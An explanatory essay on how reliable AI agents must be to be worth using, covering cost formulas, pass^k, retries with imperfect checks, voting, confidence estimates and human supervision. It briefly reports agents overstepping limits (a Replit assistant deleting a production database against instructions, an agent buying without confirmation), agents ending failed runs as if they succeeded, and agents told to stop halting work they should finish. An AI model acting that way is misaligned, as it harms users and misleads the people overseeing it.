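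The formula also assumes every failure costs the same. It still works if L is the average cost, but a few failures that nobody has seen yet may account for most of that average. Suppose 99 of every 100 failures cost $50 each and the other costs $20,000. The average is about $250, so the break-even success rate is again 98%. An agent at that rate would have one severe failure in every 5,000 requests on average. If a company tried it on 200 requests, it would see about four failures, and there is a 96% chance that none would be severe. In that case, the company would conclude that a failure costs $50 and that a 90% success rate is enough.

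Rabanser and colleagues mention severe failures such as an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleting a production database despite instructions not to, and an OpenAI agent buying something without the user's confirmation. When a failure can kill people, engineers set a separate limit for the worst outcomes. The US aviation regulator's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, too low a rate to verify with a benchmark of a few hundred tasks.

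Verifying even a 98% success rate takes many runs. To be 95% confident that an agent fails less than 2% of the time, a company would need 149 successes in a row on requests like those its customers send. For a failure rate below 0.1%, it would need almost 3,000.

### Which measure answers which question

Two hypothetical agents each average 90% success on requests spread evenly across many types. Agent A always succeeds on nine tenths of the types and always fails on the rest. Agent B succeeds 90% of the time on every type.

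| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| pass^8 | 90% | 43% |
| Expected failures if 10,000 customers each make one request | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Expected failures if staff take over the worst tenth of request types | 0 | 900 |
| Chance that one daily job succeeds 30 days in a row | 90% | 4% |

If 10,000 customers each make one request, the expected number of failures depends only on average success. A company that can't tell the request types apart has no reason to prefer either agent, even though one has twice the pass^8 of the other.

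The company still needs the average for its own mix of requests, because a benchmark usually gives each task equal weight, whereas one type of request may make up half of a company's work. The mix can also change. If the types of request that Agent A fails on become three times as common during the holidays, its failures triple, while Agent B's stay the same.

Pass^k is useful when the company can act on the pattern of failures. At $5 per check, checking all 10,000 requests costs $50,000. With Agent A, staff only need to check the 1,000 requests of the bad types, for $5,000. Agent B has no bad types to single out. A high pass^k compared with the average suggests that requests can be divided in this way, but the company needs the results for each task to identify the bad types. It must also recognise a bad type before the agent starts work. This may be difficult, since even the best models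 in *Humanity's First Exam* often got one of four nearly identical questions wrong.

Pass^k also directly measures reliability on a recurring job, such as matching the day's payments to invoices every night. Here k should be the number of nights before anyone checks the results. Agent A will either do this job correctly every night or fail on the first night, whereas Agent B will probably succeed for several nights before it fails.

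If a job has ten different steps and the agent gets each right 98% of the time, its chance of getting all ten right is 0.98^10, or 82%, assuming errors are independent and the agent never corrects one. Pass^10 doesn't measure this because it covers ten runs of the same task. Each step meets the 98% standard from the refund example, but if a failure anywhere in the chain costs $250, skipping a single $5 check at the end loses the company an average of $46 per job. For the whole job to succeed 98% of the time, each step would have to succeed 99.8% of the time.

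Time horizons give a rough idea of how long a job an agent can attempt with a reasonable chance of success, but they're a poor guide to whether anyone needs to check the result. METR describes its tasks as much cleaner than real work, and it found that agents did substantially worse when people judged their output as a whole than when it was scored automatically. A longer horizon may also save less labour than it seems to. METR pointed out in January 2026 that an agent that needs human help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take longer.

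### Do most jobs need very high reliability?

In the same January piece, METR said that tasks where reliability is critical and the results are hard to verify are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. Results that are hard to verify are expensive to check, which lowers the break-even rate. But if checking a result takes as long as doing the job, an agent whose work needs checking saves nothing, and the company has to choose between the agent without checks and a person. If we treat the person as perfect and the agent as free, the formula stays the same, with the person's wages in place of c. For a job that costs $50 in wages and $2,500 when it goes wrong, the agent is worth using only if it succeeds more than 98% of the time.

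Rabanser and colleagues argue that the autonomy that makes agents useful also makes their failures damaging. In the formula, L therefore rises as agents gain more freedom to act, so an agent reliable enough to draft refunds may not be reliable enough to pay them. Rabanser and colleagues also prefer a system that fails in expected ways to one that fails rarely but unpredictably.

An agent that fails predictably can be cheaper to use than one that fails less often but unpredictably, depending on what it costs to work around the expected failures. Suppose one agent always fails on a known 10% of requests and another fails unpredictably on 2%. If each failure costs $250, the unpredictable agent's failures cost an average of $5 per request. With the predictable agent, the company can pay a person to handle the known 10%, which is cheaper only if the person costs less than $50 for each request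 they handle.

Andrej Karpathy, who led self-driving at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, expects high reliability to take a long time. Engineers often count reliability in nines, where 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. Karpathy told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that every nine takes the same amount of work. He had a perfect ride in a self-driving Waymo car around 2014 and thought the technology was nearly ready. In his five years at Tesla, his team got through only about two or three nines. He thinks production software has the same problem, since a single mistake could leak millions of people's personal data.

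METR's curve implies that agents gain each extra nine of reliability at a roughly steady pace. On a task of length t, an agent with a 50% horizon of h has failure odds of (t/h)^β. If h keeps doubling at a constant rate, these odds fall by a factor of ten at regular intervals, or about every 16 months with a doubling time of four months and METR's shared slope. A developer whose agents succeed 90% of the time on some kind of task would then reach 99% in a little under a year and a half, and 99.9% in a little under three years. That's faster than Tesla's pace of roughly two years per nine, but still a long wait for a company that needs 99.9% reliability now. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because agents fail trivial tasks more often than the curve predicts and those failures may not decline as quickly.

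Patel objected that self-driving took so long partly because engineers had to build basic perception and common sense, which language models now provide from the start. Karpathy wasn't sure how much of this the models provide, and said they still make many mistakes. He also noted that people in remote centres help driverless cars more than passengers might expect, so these cars may not be a clear example of unsupervised use.

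Others reply that errors are acceptable in most work as long as someone can find and fix them. Karpathy himself accepts that failure does little harm in many jobs, and gives casual programming as an example. The same is true of machine-learning research, where most experiments fail anyway and one good result can make up for many failures. Researchers can also run experiments on isolated computers with a fixed budget, which limits how much money a bad run wastes.

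Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) offers some support for this view. In a sample of nearly a million actions by its customers' agents, only 0.8% seemed irreversible (sending an email to a customer, for example). But if each action independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, an agent that takes 50 actions would have a 33% chance of taking at least one irreversible action. Anthropic also used its own model, Claude, to classify the actions. Almost half of them were in software engineering, where many changes are easy to undo by restoring an earlier version.

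The ability to undo an error is also of little use if nobody notices the error. In two thirds of the failed runs on Thinkingbox-Bench, the agent changed some data and ended the conversation as if nothing had gone wrong. In interviews for *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), developers of an insurance agent said they learned of mistakes only through later consequences, such as financial losses or delays in approving patients' treatment. Similarly, when each experiment in a research project builds on the last, an unnoticed mistake in the first can invalidate the rest. The case for tolerating errors is therefore strong for code with good tests, but much weaker for insurance approvals.

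### How reliable are people?

A company that requires 99.9% reliability may be holding an agent to a higher standard than its own staff. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that people fail one trivial task in every 100 to 200, but this is only a rough guide because it cites no study and its author didn't consider the figure carefully. At those rates, if checking a task costs $5, leaving an employee's work unchecked saves money only when a mistake costs less than $500 to $1,000. Companies check people's work when more is at stake, for example by requiring a second signature on large payments.

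The person who would otherwise do the job is therefore a fairer standard than perfection. Suppose an employee costs $20 per request and fails 1% of the time, while an agent costs $1 and fails 4% of the time. If a failure costs $250, the agent's extra failures cost $7.50 per request, less than the $19 it saves. The company should use the agent even without a check, although its success rate is only 96%. A $5 check that caught every failure would save still more. If a failure costs $5,000, the extra failures cost $150 per request, and an unchecked agent costs more than the employee. The human-relative horizon in *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* also compares agents with people, but it does not include these costs.

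Equal failure rates don't make an agent and a person equally safe. Patel mentioned that a human driver makes a mistake about once every seven years. A coding agent that made one serious mistake in seven years' worth of human work would make that mistake much sooner, because it works faster and never stops. Copies of an agent are also more likely to fail at the same time. If one of a hundred employees handling refunds misreads a rule, the mistake affects one hundredth of the requests, whereas a hundred copies of the same agent may all misread it.

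### How companies and users supervise agents

Most of the companies that Pan and colleagues studied supervise their agents closely. Between April and November 2025, the researchers surveyed 306 people who build agents, and focused on 86 systems that were in use or being piloted. Of the 60 developers who answered a question about autonomy, 68% said their agent takes ten steps or fewer before a person intervenes, and 47% said fewer than five. Of the 31 who described how they evaluate their agent, 74% rely on people to judge whether its output is correct.

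In 20 more detailed case studies, Pan and colleagues found that developers often limit the harm from failures instead of waiting for the agent to become more reliable. One agent investigates faults in a company's computer systems but can only read data and write reports for engineers. Other agents make changes in an isolated copy of the system, where automatic rules check the changes before they reach the real one. Many companies start with their own employees as users, since mistakes do less harm there and experts are nearby. These measures lower L in the break-even formula, which makes an imperfect agent good enough, but they also limit what the agent can do.

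The researchers recruited many participants through their own networks and events, and they don't claim that the percentages hold for agents in general. The survey also predates the strongest current models. More recent data come mainly from Anthropic, which sells agents and benefits when customers give them more freedom.

Anthropic found that people who had used its coding agent, Claude Code, for fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users still watch the agent but step in only when something goes wrong.

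Across the wider set of agents that use Anthropic's models, 73% of actions seemed to have some human involvement. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% for highly complex ones. The lower share is worrying if agents fail complex tasks more often and their mistakes there are harder to spot. Anthropic attributes the difference to complex tasks having too many actions for people to easily approve each one. Some customers may also check the finished work without Anthropic seeing it.

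Anthropic argues that its models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It notes that METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of nearly five hours, while only one in 1,000 stretches of independent work in Claude Code lasted longer than about 42 minutes. As Anthropic acknowledges, the two numbers aren't directly comparable, because METR's is based on how long the task would take a person. The comparison also calls for caution because few owners would leave an agent alone on a job that it fails half the time.

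By mid-2026, many users had stopped checking individual actions. Anthropic reported in August that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off, and that users approved 97% of the requests they did see. Most of those requests were probably harmless, but the approval rate and the experiment on dangerous commands together suggest that many users weren't reading them. Anthropic has since made an automatic check the default on its individual and team plans, though it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

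Users were much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code asked them to approve. Some of these rejections were presumably a matter of taste, but a company with limited staff time may still get better supervision by having people review a few important decisions than by having them approve every command.

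## Can checks, retries and confidence estimates replace supervision?

If people don't read the commands they approve, a company could have software do more of the checking. An automatic check could reject a bad run and make the agent try again, or the agent could estimate its confidence and send low-confidence work to a person. Either method might make a capable but inconsistent agent usable. Kimi-K3, for example, passed 94% of the Thinkingbox-Bench tasks at least once in 20 runs, but its average pass rate was only 57%.

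To benefit from that 94%, a company needs to be able to tell which of the 20 results are good. Retries also can't help with tasks the agent always fails. Such tasks account for about 14% of Kimi-K3's failed runs on the benchmark but 70% of GPT-6 Astra's, so GPT-6 Astra, the more consistent agent, has much less to gain from retries.

### Repeating a run until a check accepts it

Suppose a check accepts every good run and a share f of bad ones, and the agent starts again whenever the check rejects a run. A run is good with probability p, and it is bad but accepted with probability (1 − p)f. The share of accepted work that is good is therefore

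p / (p + (1 − p)f)

If the check accepts 10% of bad runs (f = 0.1), retrying raises the success rate on a task from 60% to 94%, after an average of 1.6 runs. On a harder task, it raises the rate from 5% to only 34%, after about seven runs. The agent produces 19 bad runs for every good one on the harder task, and the check accepts about two of those 19.

| Success rate of one run | Accepted work that is good, f = 1% | f = 10% | f = 50% | Average runs needed, f = 10% |
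|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 84% | 34% | 10% | 6.9 |
| 30% | 98% | 81% | 46% | 2.7 |
| 60% | 99.3% | 94% | 75% | 1.6 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 1.1 |

On the 60% task, the check that accepts 10% of bad runs (f = 10%) would also raise pass^8 from 1.7% to 60%. But to reach the 98% per-run success rate that the refund example requires, the check could accept at most 3% of bad runs. On the 5% task, it could accept at most about 0.1%.

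*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives a more general formula, which covers checks that reject some good runs and agents that stop after a fixed number of attempts. Rejecting good runs mostly costs money, because the agent has to redo them. A limit on attempts matters more for hard tasks. With unlimited retries on the 5% task, 66% of requests end in a wrong result that the check has accepted. With a limit of three runs, that falls to 25%, another 13% of requests get a right result, and the company can pass the rest to a person.

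Experiments also support a low limit on retries. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had language models write short programs, with up to 200 attempts per task. They accepted programs that passed a benchmark's basic tests, then used a much larger set of tests to find out which of those worked. When they applied a penalty for each wrong program accepted, the best number of attempts was often below ten. For some weak models it was zero, because the penalty for a wrong program was larger than the reward for a right one. In many cases, a weaker model with unlimited retries couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o.

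### When errors aren't independent

The formula assumes that runs are independent of one another and that the check's mistakes are too. Suppose an agent has a 60% success rate because one of its tools is broken on 40% of days. On those days, every run fails, and the agent keeps trying until the check wrongly accepts a run. Overall, only 60% of the accepted work is good, the same as with no check. A limit of three runs would send 73% of requests to a person on days when the tool is broken.

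Differences between tasks also make the formula misleading if a company uses its average success rate. If half of its tasks have a success rate of 60% and the other half 5%, the average is 32.5%. With f = 10%, the formula then predicts that 83% of accepted work will be good, but the real figure is 64%. Iyengar gives a similar example with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small older model that succeeded in an average of 27% of its attempts at 128 maths problems. If all the problems had been equally hard, it would have solved 96% of them at least once in ten attempts. Its measured success rates on individual problems imply only 61%, because it almost never solved 44 of them.

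Errors in the check can also depend on the task, though this isn't always bad. Suppose a check misses every bad run on a tenth of tasks and catches every bad run on the rest. It still accepts 10% of bad runs on average. But if tasks have a 5% success rate and the agent retries until a run is accepted, 90% of accepted work would be good, compared with 34% if the check's errors were spread evenly across tasks. This is because no bad run is accepted on the tasks where the check works, however many times the agent retries. Retries don't help with the other tenth, and the company may not know which tasks those are.

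Shared errors do more harm when a company adds judges to improve a check. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Iyengar found that at least six of eight language models acting as judges accepted a third of the wrong answers. A majority vote can even be worse than a single judge. Suppose each judge accepts 90% of right answers. Each also accepts a third of the wrong answers 75% of the time and always rejects the rest. A single judge then accepts 25% of wrong answers. A majority vote of a large panel accepts nearly all the right answers, but also nearly all of that third of the wrong ones. If half of all answers are right, the share of accepted answers that are right falls from 78% with a single judge to 75% with the panel. Real judges met the condition for this kind of loss on MATH-500, but not on GPQA, a set of science questions.

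### Voting between runs

Without a check, an agent can also run a task several times and choose the most common result. If it succeeds 90% of the time, at least three of five runs will be right 99% of the time. This would raise pass^8 from 43% to 93%, but take five times as many runs. If the agent succeeds only 40% of the time, at least three of five runs will be right only 32% of the time. If that agent's failed runs tend to agree on the same wrong result, voting lowers its success rate.

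Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy on maths problems stayed near 43% with majority voting, even though the model solved 98% of them at least once given enough attempts. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) drew 10,000 answers to each problem and found that voting failed on many of them because the right answer came up only rarely. Voting therefore mostly helps with tasks that the agent already does fairly well.

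Iyengar's and Stroebl's experiments measure how often the chosen answer is right, so the pass^8 figures here are only calculations that assume independent runs. A company can measure the effect on its own tasks with a trial. Iyengar's method typically runs each trial task 8 to 64 times and uses known right answers to estimate how often the agent succeeds and how often the checks are wrong. It then chooses the models and divides the budget between runs and checks. On held-out tasks, its choices came within 0.8 percentage points of the best possible. Every fixed rule Iyengar tested lost at least 2.5 points in some setting.

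### How many bad runs do real checks accept?

The most accurate checks compare the final state of the data with fixed rules. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) tested a set of checks that apply such rules first, using 420 runs that experts had judged. The checks agreed with the experts on 401 runs and rejected the other 19, which the experts considered good, so they accepted no bad runs. But there were few bad runs to catch, as experts rejected only 20 of the 280 runs by four of the six models tested. A check that accepts 10% of bad runs would still have a 12% chance of catching all 20. τ²-bench's official scoring for shop tasks agreed with experts on only 90% of runs.

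*RideWay* (2026), another tool-use benchmark, uses a panel of language models to judge runs. The panel agreed with a person on 68 of 75 runs. It accepted two runs that the person rejected and rejected five that the person accepted. The published agreement statistics imply that the person rejected about half of the runs, so the panel accepted about 5% or 6% of those. With only two such errors, the true share could be from below 1% to almost 19%.

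A company needs many bad runs to estimate f well, and it can create some itself. *Veritas* (2026) generates checks automatically and tests them on three runs: an agent's original run, the same run without its last change to the database, and an empty run. If the original run was good and needed that last change, a sound check should accept only the original.

The company should repeat this test when it changes models. On three coding benchmarks, Iyengar found that checks accepted a larger share of wrong programs when stronger models wrote them. The share of accepted work that is good can still rise, because a stronger model makes fewer mistakes. If a model's success rate rises from 30% to 90% while f rises from 10% to 30%, that share increases from 81% to 97%. But a company that still assumed f = 10% would expect 99%, and would underestimate the share of accepted work that is wrong by a factor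 of almost three.

### Tasks that change records

Checking is harder when an agent changes records, because a failed run can look normal. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, 67% of failed runs did. A check that only required a clean ending, a change to the data and no error from the last tool call would accept all of them. Even if it also accepted every successful run, a 60% success rate would rise to only 69% among the runs it accepted.

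The full record of a run contains more signs of failure. Across 14 models, an average of 80% of failures involved a tool error, failed precondition or unsuccessful lookup from which the agent never recovered. For GPT-6 Astra, the share was 97%. But Astra averaged about two tool errors per run, so rejecting every run with an error would probably discard many successful ones. A useful check would have to determine whether the agent had recovered.

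A company handling a new request doesn't have the correct final database state that the benchmark uses to check the agent's work. It can write rules that block changes to another customer's account or refunds larger than the order total, but a refund for the wrong item in the customer's order may satisfy every rule.

Even when a check catches the failure, the agent may not be able to start again from a clean state. On Thinkingbox-Bench, 43% of failed runs left a change that the task didn't call for. The benchmark resets its databases before each run, but the mistake would stay in a real shop's records. If the agent refunds the wrong order and then reruns the task, the shop may pay twice.

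*E-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on making exact changes to the data in software products, shows the value of resets. Kimi-K3 averaged 74% but passed 88% of tasks at least once in three runs. A company could therefore reach 88% within three runs if it had a perfect check and a full reset after each failure. Otherwise it would get 74%, and the failed runs may leave damage.

Companies have three partial solutions:

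- **Simulation.** The agent works on a copy of the system, and the company discards the copy if the run fails. Thinkingbox-Bench shows that this is practical for databases, since every run has its own isolated copy. But a simulated customer will repeat a conversation 20 times, and a real one won't. A copy also can't show how a bank or a hotel outside the system will respond.
- **Staged changes.** The agent prepares its changes, and the system applies them only after a check. Some of the companies that Pan and colleagues interviewed already do this. It makes retries safe, but the result still depends on how many bad changes the check accepts.
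- **Rollback.** The company restores the earlier records after a failure. This works for a wrong address or a duplicate ticket if someone notices in time. It can't unsend an email or recover a refund that the customer has already spent.

### Calibration and discrimination

An agent's confidence could help a company find failures its checks miss. Calibration measures whether stated confidence matches the success rate. A well-calibrated agent succeeds on about 80% of the jobs to which it gives 80% confidence. Discrimination measures whether successes get higher confidence than failures. The usual score is the chance that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, where 50% is no better than guessing and 100% is perfect.

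Suppose two agents each succeed on 80 of 100 requests:

| | Confidence on the 80 successes | Confidence on the 20 failures | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent C | 80% | 80% | Perfect | None |
| Agent D | 99% | 90% | Poor | Perfect |

Agent C's confidence accurately predicts that about 20 requests will fail, but not which ones. Agent D is overconfident about every failure, but a company could find all 20 by reviewing every request with confidence below 95%. The Princeton study's predictability score combines how well confidence matches the actual success rate with how well it separates failures from successes, and is 0.84 for both agents.

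The separate results for calibration and discrimination matter more here. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination had generally improved on τ-bench's airline tasks, but not noticeably on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. In the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, the team suggests that developers aren't yet trying to improve discrimination directly.

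The improvement on the airline tasks is less certain than the lack of improvement on GAIA, because strong models fail few airline tasks. GPT-5.5's 16 failed runs came from only seven or eight tasks, so a single task that it failed with high confidence could change its discrimination score considerably. GAIA has more questions and more failures, and its open-ended work is probably closer to what a general assistant does.

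### Sending doubtful cases to a person

Rabanser and colleagues note that coding assistants became popular despite imperfect reliability because a person reviews their work before it takes effect. A company could keep some of that protection at lower cost by having people review only the doubtful cases.

Suppose an agent succeeds on 900 of 1,000 requests, and staff have time to review 200. If the agent's confidence doesn't distinguish successes from failures, those 200 are effectively a random sample. Staff will find about 20 of the 100 failures, and the other 800 requests will still have about a 90% success rate, however well calibrated the agent's confidence is.

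With a discrimination score of 80%, the 200 requests the agent was least confident about would contain about 57 failures, and the success rate on the rest would be about 95%. To reach 98% on the unreviewed requests, the agent would need a score of about 93%. The calculation assumes that confidence follows bell curves of equal width for successes and failures, and that staff recognise every failure they review. The second assumption is optimistic, given how often the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved dangerous commands.

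The timing of a confidence estimate also matters. Rabanser and colleagues asked for the agent's confidence at the end of each run, when the agent may already have issued a refund. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) instead estimates during the run whether a weaker model will succeed, and hands the task to a stronger one if success looks unlikely. *ReDAct* (2026) does this for individual actions, so a large model makes only the decisions where a small model's confidence is low. A stronger model is usually cheaper than a person, but it may do badly on the same tasks as the weaker one. In Iyengar's data, the success rates of two small models from different companies had a correlation of 0.80 across maths problems.

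Companies can also tell an agent to stop when something is wrong, but this may make it stop when it should continue. Peng and colleagues told agents that stopping for a good reason counted as finishing the job. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy on decisions where it should stop or change course rose from 23% to 79%, while its accuracy on decisions where it should continue fell from 82% to 67%. Decisions where it should continue were almost five times as common, so Astra made slightly fewer correct decisions overall, about 207 out of 300 compared with 215 without the instruction. The added caution is worthwhile if wrongly continuing does much more harm than wrongly stopping.

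In a follow-up on 32 tasks, Peng and colleagues told the models the rules for when an analysis is valid, but not whether stopping counted as finishing. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracy on decisions to stop rose by 25 points, to 44%, with almost no loss on decisions to continue, but Astra's accuracy on decisions to continue fell by 42 points. A company that writes such rules therefore has to test them on its own model, including on jobs the agent should finish.
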